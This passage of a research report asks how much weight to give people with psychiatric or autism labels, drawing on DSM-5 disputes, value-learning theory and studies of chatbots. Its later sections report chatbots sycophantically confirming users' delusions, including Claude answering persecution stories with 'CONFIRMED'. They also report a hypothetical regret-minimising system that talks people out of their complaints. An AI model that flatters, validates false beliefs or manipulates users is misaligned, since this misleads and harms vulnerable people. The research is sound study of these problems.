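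For example, the task force in charge of revising the DSM-5 had one member appointed to represent patients, a former president of the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), a large American advocacy organisation. According to Gagné-Julien and Friesen, critics have long accused NAMI of conflicts of interest and of representing patients badly. In 2009 a whistleblower alleged that the drug company Pfizer had paid NAMI to promote an unapproved use of an antipsychotic in children. Even if that allegation is false, one person from one organisation could not speak for everyone with a psychiatric diagnosis. Autistic people who cannot speak face a similar difficulty when fluent activists represent them.

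Some psychiatrists opposed giving patients any role in revising the diagnostic manual. When colleagues proposed including them, Spitzer called the idea "politically correct nonsense" in a 2004 article, although thirty years earlier he had changed a diagnosis after an evening in a bar with people it described.

Gagné-Julien and Friesen want the association to go further in its next edition, planned for the coming years. They propose a committee entirely of people with experience of mental health problems, and at least two such people on each committee that reviews particular diagnoses. Gamaleldin (2026), in *Permeating Boundaries of Expertise in Psychiatry*, also argues for including patients as "experience-based experts".

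Gagné-Julien and Friesen admit that no committee will represent everyone, but suggest choosing members according to the reason for including them. If patients have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, patients' organisations should choose the representatives. If the aim is to discover mistaken assumptions, the association should look for people with very different backgrounds and opinions. This is sensible, but it only partly answers Táíwò, because the members of an organisation are already a selected group.

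Táíwò would rather build new institutions than decide who should speak in the old ones, and his example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. The city began taking water from the Flint River in April 2014. Within a month, residents were reporting that their tap water was discoloured and had an alarming smell. The state's environmental department, which employed fifty scientists, insisted the water was safe and later produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents worked with scientists who had laboratories, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and showed the report was false.

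The residents were right that something was wrong with the water, but nobody can see or smell dissolved lead. Their accounts gave the scientists a reason to test and helped them choose where, and the tests established what was in the water. Believing the residents was compatible with believing science. Patients who helped plan and recruit for DecodeME played a similar role, although a genetic study takes longer than a water test to give a clear answer.

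### Three campaigns over the DSM-5

Some of a psychiatric committee's decisions depend on values, so laboratory research alone cannot settle them. Johnson, Barrett and Sisti (2013), in *The Ethical Boundaries of Patient and Advocate Influence on DSM-5* (*Harvard Review of Psychiatry*), asked how much influence advocates should have on such decisions. They argued that classifications contain value judgements and affect people's lives, and that patients and advocates should have limited influence over these aspects of a diagnosis because they know about them from experience. The article examined three campaigns, which test this proposal in different ways.

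In one of them, the charity Autism Speaks worried that the new criteria would exclude people who already had a diagnosis. Families could say with authority what a child would lose along with the label, but they could not know from experience how many children would lose it. *The Diagnosis of Autism* recounts that preliminary studies had added to the worry by testing early drafts that differed from the published criteria. Under the proposal by Johnson and colleagues, the association should have listened to families about the harm of exclusion and to researchers about how many children it would affect.

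NAMI campaigned to add a diagnosis of "psychosis risk syndrome", later called attenuated psychosis syndrome, for people with mild or early signs that might develop into psychosis. *Values and DSM-5* reports that researchers who studied high-risk patients disagreed about the details but all thought the concept useful enough to list at least as a condition for further study. Opponents feared that it would attach a psychiatric label to people with mild hallucinations. Discover's *Firestorm Over New Psychiatry Bible* reported that the American Psychiatric Association dropped it as a new diagnosis.

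Experience gave NAMI authority on the harm of getting help too late, but very little on the harm of a false alarm. A mother who watched her son become psychotic knows the first harm, but she does not know what it is like to be told at seventeen that you may be going mad, and then never to become ill. The people with most to lose from a false alarm had no organisation, since nobody could say in advance who they were.

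The hardest of the three campaigns concerned paedophilia. The diagnosis covered attraction to children who have not reached puberty, and the DSM-5 panel proposed widening it to include attraction to children who are going through puberty. B4U-ACT, a group that brings together mental health professionals and people attracted to minors, objected. Salon (2011) quoted its director, Richard Kramer, as saying that the panel relied "almost exclusively on assumptions about, and research on, sex offenders". The Aquila Report, a site hostile to the group, quoted a colleague of his who complained that prison data left out people who obey the law.

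Marmor made the same objection in 1965 to psychiatrists who generalised from their gay patients, and it is equally valid here, because a study of convicted men cannot show what people who have never offended are like. The other arguments against the old diagnosis of homosexuality do not apply. Gay activists were defending relationships between consenting adults, whereas children cannot consent. A man who is attracted to children also has no special knowledge of what sexual contact would do to them, so his experience gives nobody a reason to believe him if he says it would be harmless.

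Psychiatrists with no sympathy for the group's wider views also opposed the expansion. In *Hebephilia Is Not a Mental Disorder in DSM-IV-TR*, Frances and First (2011) argued that attraction to pubescent children should not become a disorder in the new manual either. A commentary in Psychiatric Times said the supporting studies were few and poorly conducted, and pointed out that nobody knew whether clinicians could make the diagnosis reliably. It also called acting on such an attraction a reprehensible crime and said offenders belonged in prison. In the end, the association kept its earlier criteria.

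People outside the profession can also change a manual without having any experience of the condition. The published manual used the phrase "pedophilic sexual orientation". According to *Pedophilia and DSM-5*, the association announced after significant criticism that it would remove the phrase.

On one reading, the proposal to limit advocates to matters they have experienced would exclude B4U-ACT's best argument, that the panel's studies drew on offenders. That is a point about research method, and being attracted to children does not make anyone an authority on it. But nobody has to trust Kramer to check the claim, and the objection would be equally good if a statistician had made it. The limit makes more sense if it applies only to what a committee has to take on trust. Members of B4U-ACT could tell the panel what it is like to have such an attraction and never act on it, or why someone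 in that position might be afraid to see a therapist, and the panel had few other ways to find out.

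## How a value learner could weigh a person's endorsement

A value learner needs a rule for how much to change its estimate of a person's values when they say "I stand by this" or "I wish I hadn't", whereas a committee can argue about how far to believe the patients it hears from. The learner cannot get that rule from behaviour alone, because the person's statements are also behaviour that it has to interpret.

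### Regret as a clue

In a post in his series *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong suggests that a system start by treating feelings and expressions of regret as true information about a person's reward function. People seem to treat their own regret this way, since someone who says "I shouldn't have done that" usually concludes that they wanted something else.

In his example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and then says whether they are happy with the gift. This person says "happy" after getting the sword and "unhappy" after getting the phone. Their reward function contains four unknown numbers:

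- α is how much more they value the sword than the phone.
- β is how much they like saying "happy" instead of "unhappy", whatever they received.
- γ is how much this liking changes if they received the sword.
- δ is how much it changes if they received the phone.

Armstrong considers only two planners, one fully rational and one fully anti-rational. A rational person who says "happy" after getting the sword must like saying it in that situation, so β + γ is at least zero. The same person says "unhappy" after getting the phone, so β + δ is at most zero. Both inequalities reverse for an anti-rational person. In either case, the observer learns nothing about α, because chance decided which gift arrived, and so still doesn't know which gift the person wanted, even after hearing their opinion of both.

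Under the regret assumption, the complaint about the phone shows that α is at least zero, so the person wants the sword. But they may still be anti-rational. In that case they also want to lie about wanting the sword, by acting disappointed when they get it and pleased when they get the phone. Because they are anti-rational, the lie fails both times and they tell the truth.

Armstrong addresses this by letting the person influence which gift arrives. Someone who tries to get the sword and then says they are glad to have it is probably rational, while someone who avoids it and then says they wanted it is probably anti-rational. A preference for simple explanations now counts against the alternative that the person is competent at getting swords but hopeless at talking about them, because a planner that is rational at one task and anti-rational at the other takes more code to describe. Simplicity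 could not separate values from mistakes by itself, but it helps once someone has supplied the assumption about regret.

The assumption is only sometimes true, as Armstrong admits. For example, people thank a beloved but formal relative for presents they don't want. A system would need a complicated account of when to trust expressions of regret, and without one it would again have to guess which behaviour reflects bias and which reflects values. One reader of the post imagined a person who regrets every choice, whose regret would be uninformative about any of them. Armstrong also warns against using regret alone, because this could create "a regret-minimiser". Such a system might succeed by talking people out of their complaints.

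People can also learn regret from those who judge them. A gay man in 1955 might sincerely have wished he had never acted on his desires, because he feared losing his job or believed his psychiatrist. A system that relied on his regret would have treated his desires as a mistake.

### Asking people directly

A system could ask people about their values instead of waiting for them to regret something. In a later post of *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong objects that people lie, mislead and have biases. Designers might train the system on statements that someone has marked as true or false, but the person marking them is also answering questions. If one group makes the statements and another marks them, the system learns the second group's opinion of the first. For people with a psychiatric diagnosis, this would bring back the original dispute over how much their own word should count. If clinicians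 decided which of a patient's statements showed a lack of insight, the system would learn to discount the kinds of statements that clinicians discount.

Armstrong would rather have people first identify the emotions and life stories they consider important, and train the system to recognise these. The system would interpret people's answers and ask its own questions only after that training. He accepts that this still relies on human answers but expects it to be more stable. The approach is riskier for unusual people, because the designers choose the categories before hearing from them. A system that had learned from most people what distress looks like might classify an autistic man as distressed when he flaps his hands because he is happy.

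Armstrong and Mindermann say that people's assessments of themselves also vary with their history and with how someone asks the question. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An account of someone's values and mistakes therefore also reflects the culture and personality of whoever gives it. They conclude that a system cannot simply adopt a person's own view of their rationality.

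This is a reason to ask more than once, in different words and circumstances, and to give more weight to answers that stay the same.

### The arithmetic of endorsement

A simple probability model shows how much an endorsement should change a system's mind. The model is the report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It treats a choice as either a value or a mistake and uses Bayes' rule:

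posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the choice is a value before anyone asks the person about it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the person endorses the choice if it is a value, divided by the probability that they endorse it if it is a mistake.

Suppose the experts think an unusual choice is probably a mistake, and the system starts with a probability of 0.1 that the choice is a value, or odds of 1 to 9. If people endorse 90% of such choices when they are values and 60% when they are mistakes, an endorsement is 1.5 times as likely for a value as for a mistake. One endorsement then raises the odds to 1 to 6, or a probability of about 0.14. If people endorse only 10% of mistakes, an endorsement is 9 times as likely for a value, and it raises the odds to even, or a probability of 0.5.

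| Testimony | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the choice is a value |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.10 |
| One person, who would endorse 60% of mistakes | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| One person, who would endorse 10% of mistakes | 9 | 0.50 |
| Three such people, independently | 729 | 0.99 |
| Three such people, two repeating the first | 9 | 0.50 |
| Three such people, with an even chance that two are repeating the first | 16 | 0.64 |
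| Any number of people, equally likely to endorse a value or a mistake | 1 | 0.10 |

The rows with three people hold only if the choice is a value for all three or a mistake for all three. This is a strong simplification, because some people who rock may enjoy it while others feel compelled to do it.

If the three people speak independently, their ratios multiply to 729 and the system should be almost certain. If two of them are only repeating the first, they add nothing. Even a suspicion of repetition lowers the probability considerably. If there is one chance in ten that the other two are repeating the first, the probability is about 0.88, and if the chance is even, it is only 0.64. The same discount applies to members of a support group who formed their views together and to psychiatrists who learned one theory from the same teacher.

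In the last row, testimony cannot overturn the verdict. If the label leads the system to treat endorsement as equally likely whether or not the choice was a mistake, the ratio is 1, and a thousand endorsements leave the probability at 0.1. Only other kinds of evidence, such as Hooker's blind comparison, could change it.

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that people are equally likely to endorse a choice whether or not it was a mistake. They must then also be equally likely to disown it in either case, so a patient who agrees that her choice was a mistake gives the system no evidence that it was. A psychoanalyst who treated a gay man's contentment as denial and his unhappiness as a symptom counted both as evidence for the diagnosis. Under Bayes' rule, if one makes the diagnosis more likely, the other must make it less likely.

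The hard part is estimating how often people endorse mistakes. It helps to use the checks that exposed doubtful testimony in earlier cases, which are whether the words are the speaker's own, whether pressure would have produced them anyway, and whether the speaker still agrees after recovering. But nobody can measure the rate directly without already knowing which choices are mistakes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people in *Human irrationality* partly for this reason. Researchers who study real people might never find out that they were wrong about those people's biases.

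A value learner can't infer the rate from behaviour either. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, every explanation that fits a person's behaviour also predicts what the person says, so without a normative assumption the likelihood ratio is always 1. Armstrong describes such an assumption as an extra rule for updating probabilities, and a likelihood ratio is one such rule. The model therefore still needs a normative assumption, but it expresses that assumption as a number that people can see and dispute.

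### Letting people correct their own choices

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, the economists Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied what people do when they discover that a choice conflicts with a principle they accept. Their laboratory experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They presented six basic rules of rational choice, such as transitivity, which means that someone who picks A over B and B over C will pick A over C. For each rule, participants said whether they wanted it to determine their choices between lotteries or preferred to choose for themselves.

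Participants then made a series of choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The researchers had picked lotteries that often lead people to break the rules. For example, someone offered a 20% chance of $10, a 40% chance of $6 or a 20% chance of $7 might choose the first. The third is plainly worse than the first, but if it is removed, the same person might switch to the 40% chance of $6. This breaks the rule that removing an option you didn't choose should not change your choice.

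Whenever participants had accepted a rule and then broken it, the researchers showed them the rule and their choices side by side. Participants could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or leave the conflict as it was. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

On average, about 85% of participants accepted each rule, but those who accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. Of the 468 conflicts between rules and choices, participants resolved 47% by changing their choices to fit the rule and 13% by dropping the rule, and left 37% unresolved. Fatigue may explain some of the unresolved conflicts. In another version of the experiment, where choosing for oneself cost a dollar, participants left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last.

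Participants might have been going along with any rule the researchers showed them. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as that someone who picks A over B and B over C will pick C over A. Only about 10% accepted these. When participants' choices conflicted with an opposite rule they had accepted, they changed the choices in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. So in the laboratory, people distinguished sensible rules from silly ones.

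The online results are less reassuring. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested 500 people on one of the harder rules, independence. Under this rule, someone who prefers one lottery to another will still prefer it when both are mixed in the same way with a third. Participants were much more likely to accept independence than its opposite. But when their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it in 31% of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck think online participants paid less attention, which made their answers noisier.

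People who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the independence rule about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while people who scored above average did each about equally often. Some people who seemed to be correcting themselves may therefore have been deferring to a rule they saw on a screen. Some might defer in the same way if an AI system told them that their choices conflicted with their principles.

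The experiment cannot show how often people endorse their mistakes, because Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that someone would not maintain after fully understanding it. This definition is reasonable for small lotteries, where there is little reason to think that anything has damaged people's ability to reflect. But in a manic episode or severe anorexia, the doctor and patient disagree about whether the patient's reflection is reliable.

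A value learner could still copy the design. The researchers did not decide in advance whether the rule or the choice was at fault, and they let people keep both. A system that detected a conflict between a woman's wish to be thin and her wish to live could show it to her in the same way, though she may well keep both.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

Reflection can reveal people's true preferences only if they already have them. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that economists often take for granted that they do. They describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received a mug and said what they would sell it for. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice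 as much, so the difference looks irrational, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Some economists assume that a person would have one consistent set of preferences if they could reason without error. Suppose Joe is an ordinary customer who is more likely to choose cream cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter. Infante and his colleagues ask readers to imagine him with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. It is hard to see why the cake's position would no longer affect him. Even if he could use better reasoning to work out what is in the cake, that would not determine how much he should want it.

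They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If suppliers sell identical electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Factual errors about an illness are also mistakes. If a woman with anorexia refuses food because she thinks she weighs more than she does, scales can show that she is wrong, but no measurement can correct her if she knows her weight and wants to be thinner.

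The philosopher Daniel Hausman disputed this account of the practice. In their reply, *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and his colleagues acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising. A later paper, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that economists can correct people's preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasoned their way to them. That answers the charge of inventing a hidden self, but it doesn't determine which consistent preferences are the right ones. In the mug experiment, a student could become consistent by settling on $3, $7 or anything in between.

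The objection also applies to the probability model, which treats each choice as already being either a value or a mistake. Someone who has never thought about a choice may have no settled view until somebody asks, and the question may help create the answer. A probability of 0.5 would then be wrong, because there would be no fact for the system to be unsure about. The system would also be partly responsible for the answer, much as the manager of Joe's cafeteria is for where the cake goes.

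### People who are still learning what they want

Some people have preferences but take time to discover them. Megan Carroll had heard of asexuality years before she realised that it described her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation mathematically, using the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before realising that they like thrillers best. The system learning their preferences has data only on what they choose, not on how much they enjoy it.

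They first assume that the person's average regret, in the technical sense of missed reward, shrinks towards zero over time. A system can then predict the person's best option quite well by assuming it is their latest choice. But no method can guarantee learning how much the person values everything else. A film service might correctly conclude that someone likes thrillers best without knowing whether they like comedies nearly as much or can't stand them.

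The result supports giving more weight to later choices than to earlier ones, but only for people who are getting better at pursuing what they want. Someone whose anorexia is getting worse may be getting worse at this. People also learn to avoid punishment. A gay man who learned in the 1950s to stay at home had found the best option available to him, but his later behaviour would be a poor guide to what he would choose if nobody punished him. It also would not show how much he was giving up, because the system could not know how he valued the options he had stopped choosing.

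The system can learn more under a second assumption, that the person still sometimes picks inferior options but picks them less often the worse they seem. It can then estimate how much the person values each option from how often they choose it.

Chan and colleagues found something similar when they simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. A system that knew a person's bias could often learn more about what that person wanted than it could from a perfectly rational person. In one example, a rational driver merges the same way whether or not she likes to go fast, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake too early, which reveals her preference.

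A system with the wrong theory did much worse. When it assumed that people with a systematic bias were rational apart from random slips, its conclusions could be less accurate than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias, even without its exact strength, was enough to do better. Wrongly judging someone disordered may mislead the system just as much, because it would interpret everything the person did in light of a disorder they didn't have.

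### Four policies

A designer who has to choose now could have the system follow expert consensus, follow the person's endorsement, weigh the two together, or stay uncertain and avoid irreversible acts. These policies lead to different results for a contented gay man in 1965 and a woman close to death from anorexia who refuses food.

| Policy | The gay man | The woman with anorexia | Main weakness |
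|---|---|---|---|
| Follow expert consensus | Treats his desires as a disorder | Overrides her refusal | Repeats errors that experts share |
| Follow endorsement | Accepts his desires | Lets her refuse | Cannot discount words that illness or pressure produced |
| Weigh both | Depends on the ratio it uses | Probably overrides her refusal | Someone has to choose the ratio |
| Stay uncertain and avoid irreversible acts | Leaves him alone | Keeps her alive and asks again | Waiting can do irreversible harm too |

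Following the experts makes most sense where they have evidence that the person lacks, as when controlled tests show that a helper is writing the messages. But if the experts are wrong, this approach gives them no way to find out, because it excludes the testimony of the people best placed to tell them.

Following people's own endorsements would have avoided most of the mistaken verdicts that labelled groups later overturned. But people endorse different things at different times, so a value learner would also need a way to choose which endorsement to follow. Following the latest one would mean accepting the word of the recovered anorexia patient, but also that of the man who says therapy has cured him of homosexuality.

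Weighing both is better in principle because it can treat these cases differently, but the result is only as good as the likelihood ratio. If designers ask psychiatrists how often ill patients endorse their symptoms, and the psychiatrists answer "always", the system will just follow the psychiatrists. Designers also need to know what the experts have already taken into account. If the experts formed their opinion after listening carefully to patients, adding the same testimony counts it twice.

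The right action depends on how bad each error would be, as well as on the probability that the choice is a value. In the model, that probability was 0.14 after one weak endorsement, so a mistake was six times as likely. A system that could stop the choice should leave it alone if suppressing a real value would be more than six times as bad as permitting a mistake. Destroying someone's capacity for a relationship they value might well be that bad, but stopping an autistic man from hitting his head for an hour, while someone looks for the cause, probably isn't.

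This is the main argument for the fourth policy, since a system that avoids irreversible acts can correct itself when better evidence arrives. Armstrong and Mindermann also think it can be desirable to stay nearly agnostic, because a system with a wrong model of someone's values may very confidently make disastrous decisions. The simulations by Chan and colleagues also support this caution, at least when a designer has no good theory of the person's biases.

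Uncertainty alone would not stop a system from taking over people's decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible "would take control away" from that person, who would otherwise keep making mistakes. Their framework has no neutral starting point, so failing to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding their preferences, just as manipulating them does. They note that the framework does not yet capture self-determination. Many psychiatric patients who later agreed that they had needed to be in hospital still resented the coercion, which suggests that people care about who decides as well as the result. Designers would have to add that concern explicitly, either as something people value or as a limit on what the system may do.

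The fourth policy also assumes that some option is reversible. A woman with long-standing anorexia may have no such option, because nobody can undo her death or years of forced feeding. A system deciding whether to support her refusal would have to act on its best estimate of what she wants, and it might never find out whether that estimate was right.

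## What present AI systems do with the judgements of labelled people

People already ask chatbots whether a trait is a symptom, whether a suspicion is justified and what to say to a colleague. Chatbots do not apply Bayes' rule when a user mentions a diagnosis, but every answer depends on how much they rely on the user's own account. Researchers have found that chatbots rely on it too little in some settings and too much in others.

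### Where a model's opinions come from

The language model behind a chatbot acquires its opinions in stages, which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) outline in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. The model first learns to predict a huge body of text. This may include psychiatric manuals, parents' forums and autistic people's blogs, but developers seldom disclose the mixture. Developers then collect people's preferences between replies and train a second model, the preference model, to predict those preferences. The language model learns to write replies that the preference model scores highly. Developers also write rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and may use these rules to generate more training examples.

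A small group can easily be outvoted when developers combine people's ratings. Suppose one person in fifty is autistic, and a developer asks five people chosen at random whether a sentence insults autistic people, then takes the majority answer. Autistic people will be the majority on about one panel in 13,000.

A majority vote or an average is a good way to remove careless errors. But an autistic rater who disagrees with the other four may know something they don't, and a majority vote discards her answer along with the careless ones. A written rule could protect her judgement, though somebody would still have to decide which judgements to protect.

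### Comparing models with disabled raters

In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024), 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four language models rated a set of 200 social media comments from 1 to 10. The researchers had classed 175 of them as ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people.

| Average rating of the 175 ableist comments | Toxicity | Ableism |
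|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 |

Phutane and colleagues emphasise that most of the models underrated toxicity, but three of the four came closer to the disabled raters' average than non-disabled people did. If a developer had averaged the ratings of a sample in which one person in six was disabled, the toxicity score would have been about 6.2, lower than those three models' scores. A model trained simply to match the public might therefore have done worse.

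The averages also hide large errors on individual comments. Disabled people rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. Another comment explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated that comment 1.33 for ableism, while Claude rated it 6.6. A website that relied on such scores could delete the explanation and leave up the insulting comment about autism.

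The correlation between each model's toxicity ratings of the ableist comments and those of disabled people ranged from 0.36 to 0.51, where 1 would mean that they ranked the comments identically. Some disagreement was to be expected, because each comment had only six or seven disabled raters on average, which made the standard imprecise, and because the researchers had given people definitions of toxicity and ableism that they did not give the models. In a similar exercise, *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.51 between the toxicity ratings of disabled people in India and in the United States, so the best model agreed with disabled Americans about as well as disabled Indians did.

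*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer bias when it tested four small, freely available models on 2,121 sentences. The models' labels matched those of annotators who were biased against autistic people more closely than those of autistic or accepting annotators. The models often classed "aspie" as ableist even when autistic people used it for themselves. They also classed sentences calling autism a "deficit" or "illness" as inoffensive, even after the researchers gave them 58 examples that human annotators had labelled anti-autistic. In *AUTALIC* (2024), an earlier paper on the same collection of sentences, the best model's agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

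Treating a person's name for herself as an insult is plainly a mistake. The word "deficit" is more disputed. The DSM describes autism partly in terms of deficits, but many autistic activists don't consider the word neutral. A model that must give a yes-or-no label can match only one of these views.

Autistic people don't always agree on how to label a sentence either. Rizvi and colleagues built their answer key from 283 sentences on which two autistic graduate students had reached full agreement. For *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026), two autistic adults independently labelled 100 sentences chosen at random from the same collection. They disagreed on 52, about as many as if each had labelled by tossing a coin. So there may be no shared autistic judgement for a model to match on many sentences.

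Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) obtained a more favourable result for AI in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*. They asked 110 disabled people to mark ableist phrases in short stories, explain the problem and suggest corrections, then merged the responses into one set of notes for each story. Another 106 disabled people compared these notes with GPT-4o's, believing that an AI system had written both. These participants agreed with about 72% of the notes in each set, but 44% preferred GPT-4o's overall and 23% preferred the human ones.

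The human notes were at some disadvantage because the researchers had asked for short, impersonal explanations and had used GPT-4o to draft the merged version before correcting it by hand. It is also easier to accept an explanation than to arrive at the same rating independently, so a model may write explanations that disabled people find acceptable and still misjudge which comments hurt most. All of these studies used models that developers have since replaced, so their figures may not hold for newer ones.

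### Advice for autistic users

When a user says she is autistic, a chatbot may rely on that label instead of on what else she has said about herself. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* by analysing 345,000 responses from six models. In one dilemma, a tired worker was unsure whether to join colleagues for drinks. The researchers asked the models for advice with and without saying that the user was autistic.

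Telling the models that the user was autistic made them, on average, about 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining in 74% of cases when the prompt said the user was autistic and 16% when it did not mention autism. Most models also became more likely to advise against trying new things, confronting people and going on dates. Some of the 11 autistic adults whom the researchers interviewed found the cautious advice supportive. Others found it infantilising, and one said, "It takes a statistic and smears it across everybody."

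The user had told the models that she was autistic, tired and unsure. They treated the word "autistic" as evidence that she would rather stay at home, which she had not said. This guess will suit some autistic people, and a chatbot could improve it by asking whether such evenings usually leave her glad or exhausted. The experiment made the models choose between two options, so it cannot show how often they would ask in an ordinary conversation.

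Some autistic people dislike such questions. In *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), 11 autistic people asked a GPT-4 chatbot and a disguised human adviser about their own social difficulties at work. They preferred the chatbot. *NeuroBridge* (2025), a later paper on communication tools, attributes this preference to convenience, neutrality and privacy. According to an account published by the Global Neurology Academy, the human often asked participants what they wanted to do and why, and most did not want that kind of exchange.

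A specialist who supports autistic job seekers was less impressed. When one participant wanted to make friends, the chatbot suggested walking up to people and starting a conversation, which many autistic people find uncomfortable. Wohn and colleagues report that practitioners in the study thought the advice could mislead or harm people, and that it often seemed to assume a non-autistic point of view. Jang and colleagues ask how far designers should favour what users want over what is supposed to be good for them.

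The participants and the specialist could both be right. The participants knew which adviser they found easier to use and felt safer confiding in. The specialist was predicting what would happen if they followed the advice, which neither side had observed. Until somebody tries a piece of advice, a user's liking for it and a professional's doubts about it are both weak evidence of whether it will work.

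A trial could test the prediction. Workers would first say what they wanted to change, and researchers would assign them at random to advice from the chatbot or from a specialist. A month later the researchers would ask what they had tried, what had happened and whether they would go back to the same adviser. If the chatbot's group had made as much progress as the other group, there would be little reason to share the specialist's doubts. If they had enjoyed the advice but found it useless, she would have been right about its quality.

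The workers would have to choose the trial's goals themselves. A specialist might count more small talk as progress, whereas a worker might want colleagues to put instructions in writing. Without agreement on the goal, even clear results might not settle the dispute.

Other autistic people use chatbots to change how they sound. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts by people who described themselves as autistic. Some used ChatGPT to soften blunt messages or check other people's messages for hidden meanings, and one used AI to write every email. *NeuroBridge* criticises most communication tools of this kind for encouraging autistic people to adapt to the majority, and describes a tool that instead teaches non-autistic people to understand autistic expression. The criticism is fair to make of designers, but it gives a worker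 who needs to send an email today little reason to stop using ChatGPT.

Ma and colleagues also found people using ChatGPT to explore whether they were autistic or to find words for their experience. Using it this way could spare someone the years Megan Carroll spent without realising that "asexuality" described her. But a chatbot that tends to agree with its users might confirm what they suspect about themselves whether or not it is correct.

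### Chatbots that agree with delusions

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) summarises evidence that training on human preferences encourages sycophancy, and that training a model to sound warm makes it more likely to validate false beliefs. Language related to delusions also increased over the course of long simulated conversations.

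A user who doesn't realise that the chatbot would have agreed with him anyway may take its agreement as an independent second opinion, and become more confident each time he asks.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested models in simulated conversations of 12 steps. The models tended to perpetuate delusions and to offer too little help with safety, which the paper attributes largely to sycophancy. The researchers based the scenarios on existing reports of harm, so the test shows that models can fail this way, but not how often they do with real users.

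Newer models may behave better. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a research assistant described one conversation with GPT-4o as full of "delusion reinforcement, and escalation, with a complete absence of protective factors". Another noted that GPT-5 calmed the simulated user's more delusional impulses. But a third note described GPT-5 redirecting the user and reinforcing the delusion in the same sentence. These notes cover particular conversations, so they cannot show how much the later model improved.

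Unlike a psychiatrist, a chatbot usually can't ring a patient's relatives or look up records, so it has only the user's side. If a man says that his neighbours are spying on him, he knows best how frightened he is, but he has no special authority on what the neighbours are doing. The chatbot can take his fear seriously without confirming the surveillance. Training it to reject anything that sounds delusional would lead it to dismiss some true claims, because some people with psychosis are right about the people around them, like the young woman whose partner really did leave.

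### How users rated the conversations

Sharma and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, after a smaller model had screened out irrelevant ones. They looked for three risks: that a conversation would give the user false beliefs, make moral judgements for the user, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values.

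Severe cases were rare. By Anthropic's own summary, about 1 conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 a severe risk to the user's value judgements and 1 in 6,000 a severe risk to the user's actions. In some of the conversations with a severe risk of false beliefs, Claude had answered elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". At the reported rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with that risk.

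The rates are approximate. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a classifier could confuse moderate cases with severe ones and still do well on this measure. Anthropic also used its own model to judge conversations with its own product.

The researchers then looked at over 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that were not their own. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted to partners or relatives, and then written things like "it wasn't me". But the share stayed above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

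The study compared different conversations and did not follow the same people over time, so it does not show that people like such conversations at first and regret them after acting on the advice. The researchers also often identified the harmful conversations by the user's expressions of regret, and users who say they regret following Claude's advice can be expected to give it a thumbs down.

The false beliefs are more troubling, because most users who acted on them expressed no regret. Armstrong proposed treating regret as evidence of what a person really wanted. A system that did this could learn from the person who regretted sending a message, but not from someone who had cut off his family over an imaginary conspiracy and still believed in it.

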